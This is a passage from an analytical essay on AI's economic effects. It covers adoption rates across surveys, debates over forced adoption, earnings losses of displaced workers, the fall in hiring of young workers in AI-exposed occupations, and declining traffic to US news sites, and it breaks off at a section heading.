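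Narayanan and Kapoor have kept this timescale but revised some of their surrounding claims. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they explained that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In a talk abstract published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) in May, Narayanan wrote that the possibility of AI automating most cognitive labour "is worth taking seriously", although the effects would still unfold over decades. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with past patterns, for example if AI begins to improve itself. He took that possibility seriously but argued that no single laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

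The original essay said that keeping control of AI would not require drastic policy interventions. By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, were calling for "dramatic institutional change" and announcing a research organization whose work would include measuring progress towards self-improving AI. They still regard organizations as the main bottleneck. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognizable in 2035.

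Flight makes a related argument from the S-curve, the pattern in which a technology spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it runs out of new users. This is reassuring about the long run, but adoption can still be abrupt in the middle of the curve. If the share of firms using AI intensively starts very small and doubles every year at first, it would take a little over six years to go from 10% to 90% on a standard S-curve. That is much shorter than a career, and it gives a government little time to design and pass a new system of income support.

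Slow adoption protects a firm's staff, but it does little to keep papers from flooding journals and makes their backlogs worse. An author can start using AI to write papers in an afternoon, while a journal needs meetings, rules and perhaps new software before it can use AI to review them. If individuals adapt faster than organizations, submissions can outgrow journals' capacity to read them long before AI has changed the average workplace.

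People can believe that AI has external costs without expecting rapid change. Acemoglu, for example, warned about excessive automation, but according to Lichtenberg he is among those who expect gaps in AI's capabilities and organizational difficulties to slow adoption.

### What AI has added to output so far

If AI is an ordinary useful technology, it should eventually make the economy more productive. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated AI's economic effects so far using the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. About 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which does not count towards US output, so the building boom raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Together with the stock market boom, which encouraged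 people to spend more, it raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points.

The estimate covers the effects of spending money on AI. Furman left out productivity gains from using it, calling the signs of them "debatable and not large", and cautioned that the figures come from a single model.

In July, Furman had given estimates of AI's effect on productivity, which Feng (2026) reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). Furman thought AI might have added about 0.5 percentage points in total since the end of 2019, a period in which US output per hour grew by an average of 2.1% a year. Furman's best guess was that annual growth would rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, well short of the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Over ten years, that extra point would make output per hour about 10% higher than without it.

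Other economists see little or no effect from AI yet. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told Feng that the gains of 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that this measure, adjusted for how hard firms are working their staff and machines, grew by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found small effects on productivity and the labour market, and noted that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

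Small effects at this stage are consistent with the slow-adoption view. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) explains that general-purpose technologies usually improve first, firms then adopt them, and measurable productivity gains come last. But effects would also be small shortly before the steep part of an S-curve. For now, the national figures show neither a collapse in demand nor the large gains that are supposed to compensate for lost industries.

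The building boom could also be hiding some lost demand. If the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, according to Furman's model. That would be a noticeable slowdown, but far short of a recession.

### Benefits that adopters do not receive

An externality can also be a benefit, in which case people use a technology too little. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. The owner pays for the car, but pedestrians and other drivers are safer too. Kapoor and colleagues also criticize bans on legal advice from AI. The external benefit of such advice would go to tenants who never asked for it, who may still get their repairs done if their landlord expects tenants to know their rights.

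Medical advice from AI can also help people who don't use it. If an AI system correctly tells someone to get a persistent cough tested for tuberculosis, other passengers on that person's bus may avoid infection. If it correctly identifies a rash as harmless, a doctor can see another patient instead. Wrong advice has the opposite effect, so these benefits depend on how reliable the system is.

Firms can also learn from one another's experiments. Furman told Feng that some companies had become less productive because they were paying people to work out how to use AI, while perhaps 10% had succeeded and were gaining a lot. Suppose a trial costs a company $1 million and saves it $800,000, and rivals that copy the results save another $500,000. The economy gains $300,000 overall, but the company loses $200,000, so it has no reason to run the trial.

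The argument for further encouraging people to adopt AI depends on what others gain, because people who expect large benefits for themselves already have a reason to adopt it. In *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, Smith (2026) cites studies that found large benefits to consumers from online shopping and to households from good internet access. Similar gains to AI users would not by themselves show that adoption is too slow.

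Those gains come from particular uses of AI, and they do not cancel the harm from other uses. A clinic might use too little AI while authors who send worthless papers to journals use too much, and a general subsidy would encourage both to use more. Organizations can also get many of the benefits without replacing anyone. The legal aid office in the earlier example helped the most people when it used AI and kept its lawyers.

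## Are firms and workers forced to adopt AI?

The first disagreement is over whether anyone can decline to use AI. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, firms automate even though they would all earn more if they automated less. If AI is an ordinary useful technology, most firms adopt it because it helps them, and the others can wait and see.

Adoption counts as forced only if the data show that adopters gain at the expense of non-adopters and that the people who decide to adopt would prefer that nobody did. Ordinary competition often meets the first condition, since a bakery with a better oven takes customers from the bakery next door. It might also meet the second, because both bakers might wish that nobody had invented the oven so that they could charge more for bread. Their customers would disagree, so firms' shared wish that nobody had a technology does not show that society loses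 from it.

### How many firms use AI

Most American businesses still don't use AI. The US Census Bureau regularly asks employers whether they used it in the previous two weeks. By 1 November 2026, 25.0% said yes, up from 17.3% a year earlier, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Bureau's figures by the consultancy Kent Applied. Older figures are not comparable because the Bureau used to ask only about AI used in "producing goods or services", while since November 2025 it has asked about any business function (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In October 2026, after an executive order, it also replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question, but the reported rate hardly changed.

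Few businesses respond to the Bureau's AI questions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a longer set of these questions, asked between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%.

Other surveys give very different adoption rates, largely because they cover different firms. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, leaves out businesses with fewer than ten employees (The Brussels Times, *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census figures with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey and payment records from the finance company Ramp.

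| Source and date | Who it covers | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Eurostat, 2025 | EU businesses with at least 10 employees | 20% |
| US Census Bureau, to 1 November 2026 | US businesses with employees | 25.0% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | US businesses in its records that paid for AI that month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, published February 2026 | Firms in four countries, according to their executives | 69% |
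| McKinsey, May to June 2026 | 1,719 people in 97 countries, over a third of them at organizations with revenue above $1 billion | Nearly 90% |

Larger firms are more likely to use AI, so counting firms understates how many workers it reaches. In the Census data for the winter of 2025–26, 18% of firms used AI, but *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the rate at 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

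Most firms can clearly still survive without AI, since those that could not would have adopted it by now or closed. In the EU, the share of businesses using AI ranges from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, although both countries belong to the same single market. However, many of those businesses sell only locally, and pressure to adopt could still be strong in fields such as finance and professional services, where 50% to 60% of very large American firms already used AI.

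### What adopters gain, and from whom

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected their firm's employment over the previous three years, and nine in ten said the same of productivity. Even if every firm that reported a productivity effect used AI, those firms would be only about one in seven AI users. Non-adopters can hardly have lost much to rivals whose productivity had not changed. The executives expected larger effects over the next three years, with average gains of 1.4% in productivity and 0.8% in output, and a 0.7% cut in employment. A gap of that size would rarely ruin a firm that did not adopt AI, though a few adopters may gain far more than the average.

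Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI more widely also performed better commercially, but this does not prove that AI was the cause, because successful firms have more money to spend on new technology. Even if AI was the cause, the gains may not have come from rivals. Suppose adopters' sales grow by 6% and other firms' by 2%. AI may have added 4 points to the adopters' growth without hurting anyone. Alternatively, all the firms would have grown by 4% without AI, and the adopters took 2 points from the rest. Only the second case meets the first condition for forced adoption, and simply comparing adopters with non-adopters cannot show which case occurred.

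### Why firms and workers adopt or hold back

These adoption rates do not show whether users of AI would prefer that nobody used it. American businesses with no plans to adopt AI most often say that it does not apply to their work, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Those firms, at least, do not seem to feel much pressure to adopt it.

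Adoption has also followed firms' plans fairly closely. According to the technology news site TechInformed, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study found that just over 20% of businesses expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026. This suggests that firms planned their adoption rather than rushing into it, but firms can also plan for pressure they expect. The same study found that early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries, so the reasons firms give in surveys may be a poor guide to what drives adoption.

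Workers may start using AI before their employer decides whether to adopt it. About 41% of the American workforce used generative AI for work in November 2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). In the Census data, 23% of firms had workers who used AI for some of their tasks, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. Employers' policies don't explain all of this use, and some workers may have felt they had to keep up with colleagues.

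Social pressure can also discourage people from using AI. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American remote workers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations, and told them they might get more work if an evaluator approved. Workers followed the recommendations less often when the evaluator could see how much they relied on AI, and their performance suffered. They feared that heavy reliance would suggest they lacked confidence in their own judgment. These workers used AI too little for their own good, whereas a trap would lead them to use it too much.

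### Block, Klarna and layoffs blamed on AI

On 26 February 2026, the American payments company Block announced it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, wrote on X that most companies would make similar changes within a year, and that he would rather act "on our own terms than be forced into it reactively". Block's shares rose roughly 20% the next day.

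Dorsey was predicting pressure, and his forecast looks too early, since only a quarter of American businesses reported using AI eight months later. The share price shows that investors expected higher profits, but those could come from a smaller wage bill, without any loss to Block's rivals. Investors' reaction can still create pressure, because executives who own shares in their companies now have a reason to announce similar cuts.

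Executives also have a reason to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, a practice known as "AI washing". Citing AI lets them sound ready for the future instead of admitting that they overhired. Block had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019, and Dorsey has admitted to hiring too many people during the pandemic.

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 2.0% saw a decrease, 2.3% an increase and 95.7% no change, almost the same as two years earlier. These figures count a five-person shop the same as Block, so they could miss large cuts at a few big companies. They also don't show that every company citing AI for job cuts is making excuses, since Bonney and colleagues found that firms were more likely to report cuts if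 they used AI in more parts of the business or had invested more in it.

Other companies have found that they went too far. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna started recruiting people again while keeping the assistant. Competition did not stop Klarna from changing course and may have encouraged it, because dissatisfied customers could leave.

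### A developer that held back

AI developers compete hard to release better models, but competition does not push every finished model onto the market. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). No law or agreement with rivals required OpenAI to withhold it.

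OpenAI's decision to wait is weak evidence that firms that merely use AI can choose not to adopt it. OpenAI had selfish reasons to wait, because an unreliable model could lose it customers and expose it to lawsuits. It also had other models to sell in the meantime, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A firm that replaces its staff with AI bears only a small part of the resulting fall in spending, so it has less reason to hold back. An accountancy firm that gave up AI would also have to compete on price with hundreds of others that still used it.

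### What people would pay for everyone to leave

An experiment on social media shows how to test directly whether people are trapped into using a product. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students how much they would have to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The main results cover 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

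The students first considered leaving alone, then leaving when the other participating students at their university had also been asked to leave for money. Finally, they chose between keeping things as they were and deactivating every participant's account, including their own. The choices involved real money, and a computer drew the payment at random so that students could not gain by exaggerating how much they needed. The last two choices would take effect only if the researchers recruited more than two-thirds of a university's students. These were the average answers.

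| Choice | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | Must receive $55 | Must receive $47 |
| Leave when the others have been asked to leave | Must receive $39 | Must receive $37 |
| Have everyone leave | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

TikTok is worth $55 to its average user compared with being left out while others use it. This is the standard measure of consumer benefit (first row). Compared with a campus where nobody uses TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off. Adding the two figures, being left out while others use it costs about $79 relative to a campus where nobody does.

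In the middle row, the average student still wanted to be paid $39 to quit TikTok even when the others were asked to quit too. The trap therefore resembles a prisoner's dilemma, because if everyone promised to quit, each student would be tempted to come back.

Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with map apps to check that students were not simply hostile to technology companies. Users did not want to pay for everyone to stop using map apps. The study's main weakness is that only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused may value the platforms more. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram.

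### Parents who buy AI and would ban it

The nearest equivalent for AI is an experiment with about 2,000 parents of teenagers. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked the parents what they would pay for a three-month AI subscription worth $60 for their child if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. The amount rose by $1.83 for every 10-percentage-point increase in use, and by more than 60% in total between 20% and 80%.

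Some parents also read that students who had used AI without restrictions later scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning when they had to work without it. This made them much more pessimistic about AI's effects, but in the main experiment it barely changed what they would pay. It also made them more likely to prefer that no student could use AI (57%, compared with 44% of the parents who hadn't read the warning).

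This is good evidence of pressure to keep up, but the pressure does not account for most of the demand. The reported increases imply that parents would pay roughly $18 even when only a fifth of other teenagers used AI, compared with $29 when four-fifths did. The sample was also selective, since only about half of the people recruited passed a comprehension question about the payment rules.

It is less clear which kind of trap the parents are in. Bursztyn and colleagues compare their situation to a prisoner's dilemma. But in a smaller follow-up with 200 parents, most said they would not let their child use AI if other children did not use it. If they meant it, this is a coordination trap, and a school could end it by getting parents to agree not to allow AI use. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that companies may also overinvest in AI for fear of falling behind, but they did not test this.

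### A test for workers and firms

The question about a ban did not involve money, so it does not show how much parents would pay for one. Nobody appears to have measured what students, workers or firms would pay for everyone around them to stop using AI. Researchers could start by offering the three choices from the social media experiment to people who compete directly, such as freelance translators on one platform. For translators who would want payment to give up AI alone, the other two answers would show what kind of situation they are in.

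| If everyone gave up AI | If the others had already given it up | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Would want payment | Either answer | No trap, because they prefer a market with AI |
| Would pay for this | Would still want payment to give it up | A prisoner's dilemma, in which an agreement needs enforcement |
| Would pay for this | Would give it up without payment | A coordination trap, in which a believable agreement would hold |

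Firms are harder to test this way, because a real agreement among competitors to avoid a technology could break competition law. Researchers could instead offer free AI tools and training to half the estate agents in some randomly chosen towns and to none in others. They would then compare sales between the two groups of towns, counting only agents who received no offer. If those agents did worse where their rivals had been offered AI, the rivals' gains came partly at their expense. The researchers would also have to track fees and service quality to see whether customers benefited, since any improvement in one firm's service can take sales from its competitors.

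## Do displaced workers find comparable work?

How much displaced workers' spending falls depends on the income replacement rate, the share of their lost income that is replaced. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas set this rate at 30% in their main example. Evidence from past layoffs suggests that new work restores more than 30% of lost wages, but well short of all of them. The clearest change so far in the AI era is that fewer young people are getting a first job in the occupations AI could affect most.

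### What earlier mass layoffs did to pay

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, used state records to follow people who left Pennsylvania firms between 1980 and 1986. All of them had worked for the same firm for at least six years, and each firm's workforce had shrunk by at least 30%, so most had probably lost their jobs for economic reasons. The study compared them with people who stayed with one employer throughout. These are the average annual earnings of those who left in the last quarter of 1981, in 1987 dollars.

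| | Displaced workers | Workers who kept their jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–79 | $21,868 | $24,672 |
| 1982 | $15,669 | $24,748 |
| 1986 | $19,759 | $27,767 |

By 1986 the displaced workers were earning about $2,100 less than in the 1970s. That gap understates their loss, because the other group's pay had risen by about $3,100 in the meantime. With the same rise, the displaced workers would have earned about $24,960. They were earning 79% of what they could have expected, up from 71% in 1982. Across everyone in the study, the loss five years after leaving was about 25% of earlier earnings.

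Displaced workers lost more from lower pay in their new jobs than from unemployment. Some had skills that suited one employer, and others lost a union wage or the higher pay that comes with seniority. Even those who found work in the same industry lost a lot. The replacement rate can therefore stay below 100% for years after everyone is back at work.

About a quarter of the long-serving workers who left never appeared in the state's earnings records again. Jacobson and colleagues excluded them because some had probably moved away or become self-employed. Including them would have raised the loss by about 15 percentage points. Earnings from new work therefore replaced between 60% and 75% of the old pay, and benefits would have added to that. At those rates, over-automation in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's seven-firm example would be between 11 and 17 percentage points instead of 30. The true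 figure could be lower still, because workers with this much seniority made up only about 18% of those displaced nationally and had more to lose than most.

Later research finds similar losses elsewhere. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, found that people who lost jobs in Washington State during the Great Recession earned less mainly because their hourly pay dropped and was slow to recover. Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2025), in *Job Displacement and Earnings Losses*, found that people who were out of work for little or no time lost no earnings on average, while those out of work for a long time had large and lasting losses.

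This suggests that the replacement rate depends on how many people are looking for work at once. Claims staff replaced by one insurer may soon find jobs at others, but if every insurer replaces its claims staff in the same year, the workers' searches take longer and the rate falls for all of them. Jacobson and colleagues also found especially large losses where the local job market was depressed. Slow adoption of AI would therefore reduce the loss of demand by displacing fewer people each year and helping each of them recover more of their pay.

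Workers displaced by technology seem to fare somewhat worse than other displaced workers. Economists at Goldman Sachs identified occupations that new technologies had disrupted since 1980 and tracked their workers through long-running federal surveys, according to the television station KTVZ. Those who lost their jobs took about a month longer to find a new one than people who lost jobs in more stable occupations, and their real earnings losses were over 3% larger (Fortune, April 2026). Many moved into more routine work because the technology that displaced them had also made their skills less valuable.

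### People who lost jobs between 2023 and 2025

Every two years the US government surveys people who recently lost jobs because their employer closed, moved, had too little work or abolished their position. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) counts 3.3 million people who lost jobs they had held for at least three years between 2023 and 2025, about 750,000 more than in the previous survey. By January 2026, 66.1% of them were working again, almost the same share as two years earlier. But of those who had moved from one full-time job to another, about 49% earned as much as before, down from 62%.

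Pay after displacement has clearly got worse, but it is much less clear that AI is the reason. Nearly a fifth of these workers came from manufacturing, and the Bureau's categories do not show which jobs AI had taken over. Office workers had no more trouble finding jobs than factory workers, though they should have had more if AI were closing off office work in particular. Among managers and professionals, 65.3% were working again, the same share as in production and transport, and the figure for sales and office staff was 69.2%.

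The most useful evidence would come from tracking what people earned after AI took over their work. Goldman's research covers earlier technologies, and the Bureau's survey combines all causes of displacement, so neither gives a replacement rate for AI.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

Suppose an accounting firm has high exposure to AI, meaning that AI could do most of its tasks. The firm lays off nobody, but when five trainees leave, it replaces them with five experienced accountants. Its total employment stays the same, but it has stopped hiring beginners. A newspaper could truthfully report that AI threatens this firm's jobs, that AI has eliminated no jobs there, or that AI has kept young people from being hired.

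Layoffs that employers attribute to AI are the least reliable of these measures, because of AI washing. Claims for unemployment benefits do not depend on the employer's explanation. California Policy Lab's *Tracking AI Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (2026) compares claims across occupations with different exposure to AI. It finds that, up to May 2026, claims from exposed occupations had not surged statewide but had increased among exposed workers with college degrees. In California Policy Lab's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tool Linking AI Exposure to Unemployment Insurance Trends*, Ben Hyman, one of the researchers, also pointed to increases in the Bay Area and some technology-heavy sectors. These claims would not include the trainees whom the accounting firm never hired.

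### Fewer openings for beginners

The best-known evidence on young workers comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed its records, which covered 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, and updated their results in August. They grouped occupations into fifths by exposure to AI.

Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three fifths rose by about 10%. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the rest. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

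The gap between occupations exposed to AI and those not exposed opened because employers in the exposed ones hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell in both groups. Their employment declined most in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and held steady or grew where people mostly use it as an aid. Base pay barely changed.

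Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline. Occupations exposed to AI differ from others in many ways, and the next table shows how the study's main estimate changes after adjusting for some of these differences. The table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth.

| Difference allowed for | Gap in employment growth, percentage points |
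|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Rising interest rates were a leading explanation, because they rose sharply in 2022, but controlling for them barely changes the estimate. Controlling for education changes it much more. If the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, or if their job prospects worsened for some other reason, half of the gap may be unrelated to AI. But AI is particularly good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so controlling for education may also remove part of AI's own effect. With all three controls, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero.

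The timing also makes it harder to attribute the change to AI. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic and had been losing ground since mid-2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. But a return to normal can't fully explain the change, because the gap was back at its pre-pandemic level by late 2022 and kept widening for over three more years.

A more serious doubt is that ADP's clients may not represent the country. They are larger than average and have more workers in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 percentage points in the ADP data but about 2 points in a large national survey, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

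Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used government payroll records from 21 states to compare workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44. By late 2025, young workers' employment in exposed industries had fallen by about 16%, after allowing for trends among older workers and in other industries. But the same calculation gives a fall of about 15% for the 2001 recession and its aftermath, and 18% for the 2008–09 recession. Beginners lose out when employers become cautious, whatever the cause. Employment of older workers in exposed industries fell in both recessions but seems to have held up this time.

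Studies that track which employers use AI do not agree either. Meng and Chen cite one that found slower hiring of junior staff at firms adopting AI, and another that found firms using the coding assistant Copilot hired more junior software engineers. In Denmark, young workers' employment in exposed occupations also fell, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI than at others, which is hard to explain if AI was the main cause.

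AI has probably reduced openings for beginners in some occupations, especially those where it can do whole tasks alone, but it could account for a small or large share of the 19% gap. The usual replacement rate doesn't cover these young people, because a graduate who never gets a job has no previous wage to replace. Shops still lose the money that graduate would have spent.

### Total employment

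Researchers have found little change across the workforce as a whole. The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, used national survey data to track the mix of occupations for 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The share of workers in jobs highly exposed to AI stayed almost constant, and unemployed people were no more likely than before to come from such jobs, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, by the same researchers. The mix changed slightly faster than it did when computers and the internet arrived, but this began before ChatGPT's release. The researchers say that their method could miss small, early disruptions but would detect widespread ones.

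Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, used more detailed data. They linked a survey of Danish workers' chatbot use to official records and compared how earnings and hours changed with adoption. They could rule out average effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, for both workers and workplaces. Employers had reorganized tasks instead, and some workers who used chatbots had moved into better-paid occupations.

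The Danish results cover only two years, ending in late 2024, when AI was far less capable than it is now. The method, which compares adopters with non-adopters, also can't detect a loss of sales that affects both equally. This matters for the demand argument because one firm's layoffs could reduce sales at every firm in the country.

A finding of no effect is also weaker evidence than it may seem when AI use is still light. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses surveys in which American workers reported using generative AI for about 4% to 6% of their working hours and saving about 1.4% to 2.2% of their total hours. Even if employers had turned every saved hour into job cuts, total employment would have fallen by only about 2%. Meng and Chen re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison and found that it could not exclude this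 extreme case. Each 100 hours of AI use saved about 36 hours of work, and the data were compatible with job losses equivalent to as many as 39 hours. The calculation assumes that all occupations respond to AI in the same way, and Meng and Chen made some of their choices after seeing the results. Still, the national surveys rule out catastrophic job losses much more firmly than modest ones.

Goldman Sachs economists estimated that AI had removed about 25,000 American jobs a month over the previous year, or about 16,000 after counting the jobs it supported (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month*). That loss is noticeable beside the 71,000 jobs a month that the US economy has added on average in 2026, but tiny beside the 5.3 million people whom employers hired in June or the 1.8 million they laid off or dismissed (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *Job Openings and Labor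 Turnover*). The number of layoffs had not changed from May.

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add around 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4.0%, according to official figures reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). First estimates often change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics initially reported 165,000 new jobs for October in *The Employment Situation* (2026), but a month later it cut its combined total for September and October by 78,000.

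Unemployment fell because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people in November, and by a million over the year. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua, in *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), that with almost no net immigration, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month was enough to keep unemployment from rising. If so, job growth is low because few people are joining the labour force. But a low unemployment rate can also hide the difficulties of first-time job seekers, because people who have never worked and stop looking are not counted as unemployed. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, trace the decline among young workers mainly to fewer people entering jobs directly from outside the labour force.

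### Whether spending has fallen

There is no sign yet of the fall in demand that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas predict. A shortage of demand normally raises unemployment and slows inflation, but in November the United States had unemployment of 4.0% and inflation of about 3.7%. Hourly wages rose only 3% over the year, so an hour's pay bought slightly less than a year earlier. That limits workers' spending, but rising prices can have this effect without AI.

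The payroll data suggest why an effect would be hard to see. Exposed occupations employed about 57% of the 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample in 2022, and that age group made up less than a tenth of all workers. If the number of young workers in those occupations had grown by 10% instead of shrinking by 11%, total employment in the sample would be at most about 1.2% higher. The missing income is a smaller share of the total, because beginners usually earn less than average and some of these people found other work. Even if AI caused the whole gap, other spending, including the data-centre boom, could easily have offset the lost income.

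The effect on spending also depends on where the saved wages go. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) finds that the firms most exposed to AI replaced each dollar of labour with about 3 cents of AI spending. In Citrini Research's scenario, AI suppliers received half of the saved wages. If 3 cents is closer to the truth, firms keep nearly all the savings, and spending would hold up better if they cut prices than if they paid wealthy owners more. The paper's figure measures substitution within individual firms and does not show changes in total employment or spending.

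Researchers could learn more from local data than from national totals by comparing restaurant and shop sales in places where many exposed workers had lost jobs with sales in similar places where few had. The pattern in the Bay Area's benefit claims makes it an obvious place to study, but much of the new AI wealth also goes there, so total sales could rise even if the people who lost their jobs were spending much less.

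## What has happened to publishers, reference sites and software makers

National job figures can hide the collapse of a single industry. The best evidence on individual industries comes from internet businesses, where AI has competed with people longest. Some of these businesses have lost most of their visitors or customers, but that alone does not mean society is worse off. That also depends on whether the businesses produce less or only earn less, whether their users are better off, and whether AI relies on the work it displaces.

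### Visits to news sites

US visits to top news sites fell 30%, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026, according to estimates from the web traffic company Similarweb that Axios published in September 2026 (Flynn and Fischer, 2026, *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*). The data reportedly cover roughly 100 sites (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Axios says AI is breaking the link economy*).

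Axios labels this figure as total traffic in its chart, but 47.6 million is too low to be a monthly total for 100 sites. The New York Times alone had 406.3 million visits in July 2026, according to *Current top 10 US news sites lost 32% of traffic* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The 50 biggest US news sites had 3.1 billion visits that month, an average of about 62 million each, so Axios's figure may be an average per site. The percentage fall would be the same whether the figure is a total or an average.

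The choice of starting point matters more. Americans read more news than usual in November 2024, the month of a presidential election. Visits to the 50 biggest sites peaked in July 2024, when a gunman wounded Donald Trump and Joe Biden left the race, and were 37% lower two years later. Visits to the ten biggest sites fell 15% in the year to July 2026, which is probably a better guide to the recent trend. The decline is widespread. In September 2026, 45 of the 50 biggest sites had fewer visits than a year earlier, according to Press Gazette's *Top 50 US news websites* (2026).

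AI is only one cause of publishers' falling traffic. By 2024, Facebook's referrals to news sites had already halved in a year (Majid, 2024, *Facebook's referral traffic for publishers down 50% in 12 months*). *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that visits from people who go straight to a site declined after May 2024, along with visits from search. Figures for single sites can mislead. The Daily Mail's US visits fell 53% in the year to September 2026, but it had changed its web address in April.

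Search visits to the 50 sites fell by 42% in the two years to July 2026, not much more than the 37% fall in all visits. If search supplied a third of visits at the start, it accounts for less than 40% of the lost visits. The rest used to come directly, or from social media and other links. Some of those readers may now ask a chatbot for the news, and others may have lost interest after the election. AI services supply an average of only 0.4% of visits to these sites.

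Some readers have moved to other publications. Visits to Substack, which hosts newsletters by independent writers, rose by 179% in the three years to July 2026, while visits to The New York Times barely changed. Across the world's million biggest websites, visits have fallen 12% from their peak, but visits to sites outside the top 100 have hardly changed, according to Southern (2026), in *Visits To The Top Million Websites Fell 12%, Data Shows*.

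### How much AI summaries reduce clicks

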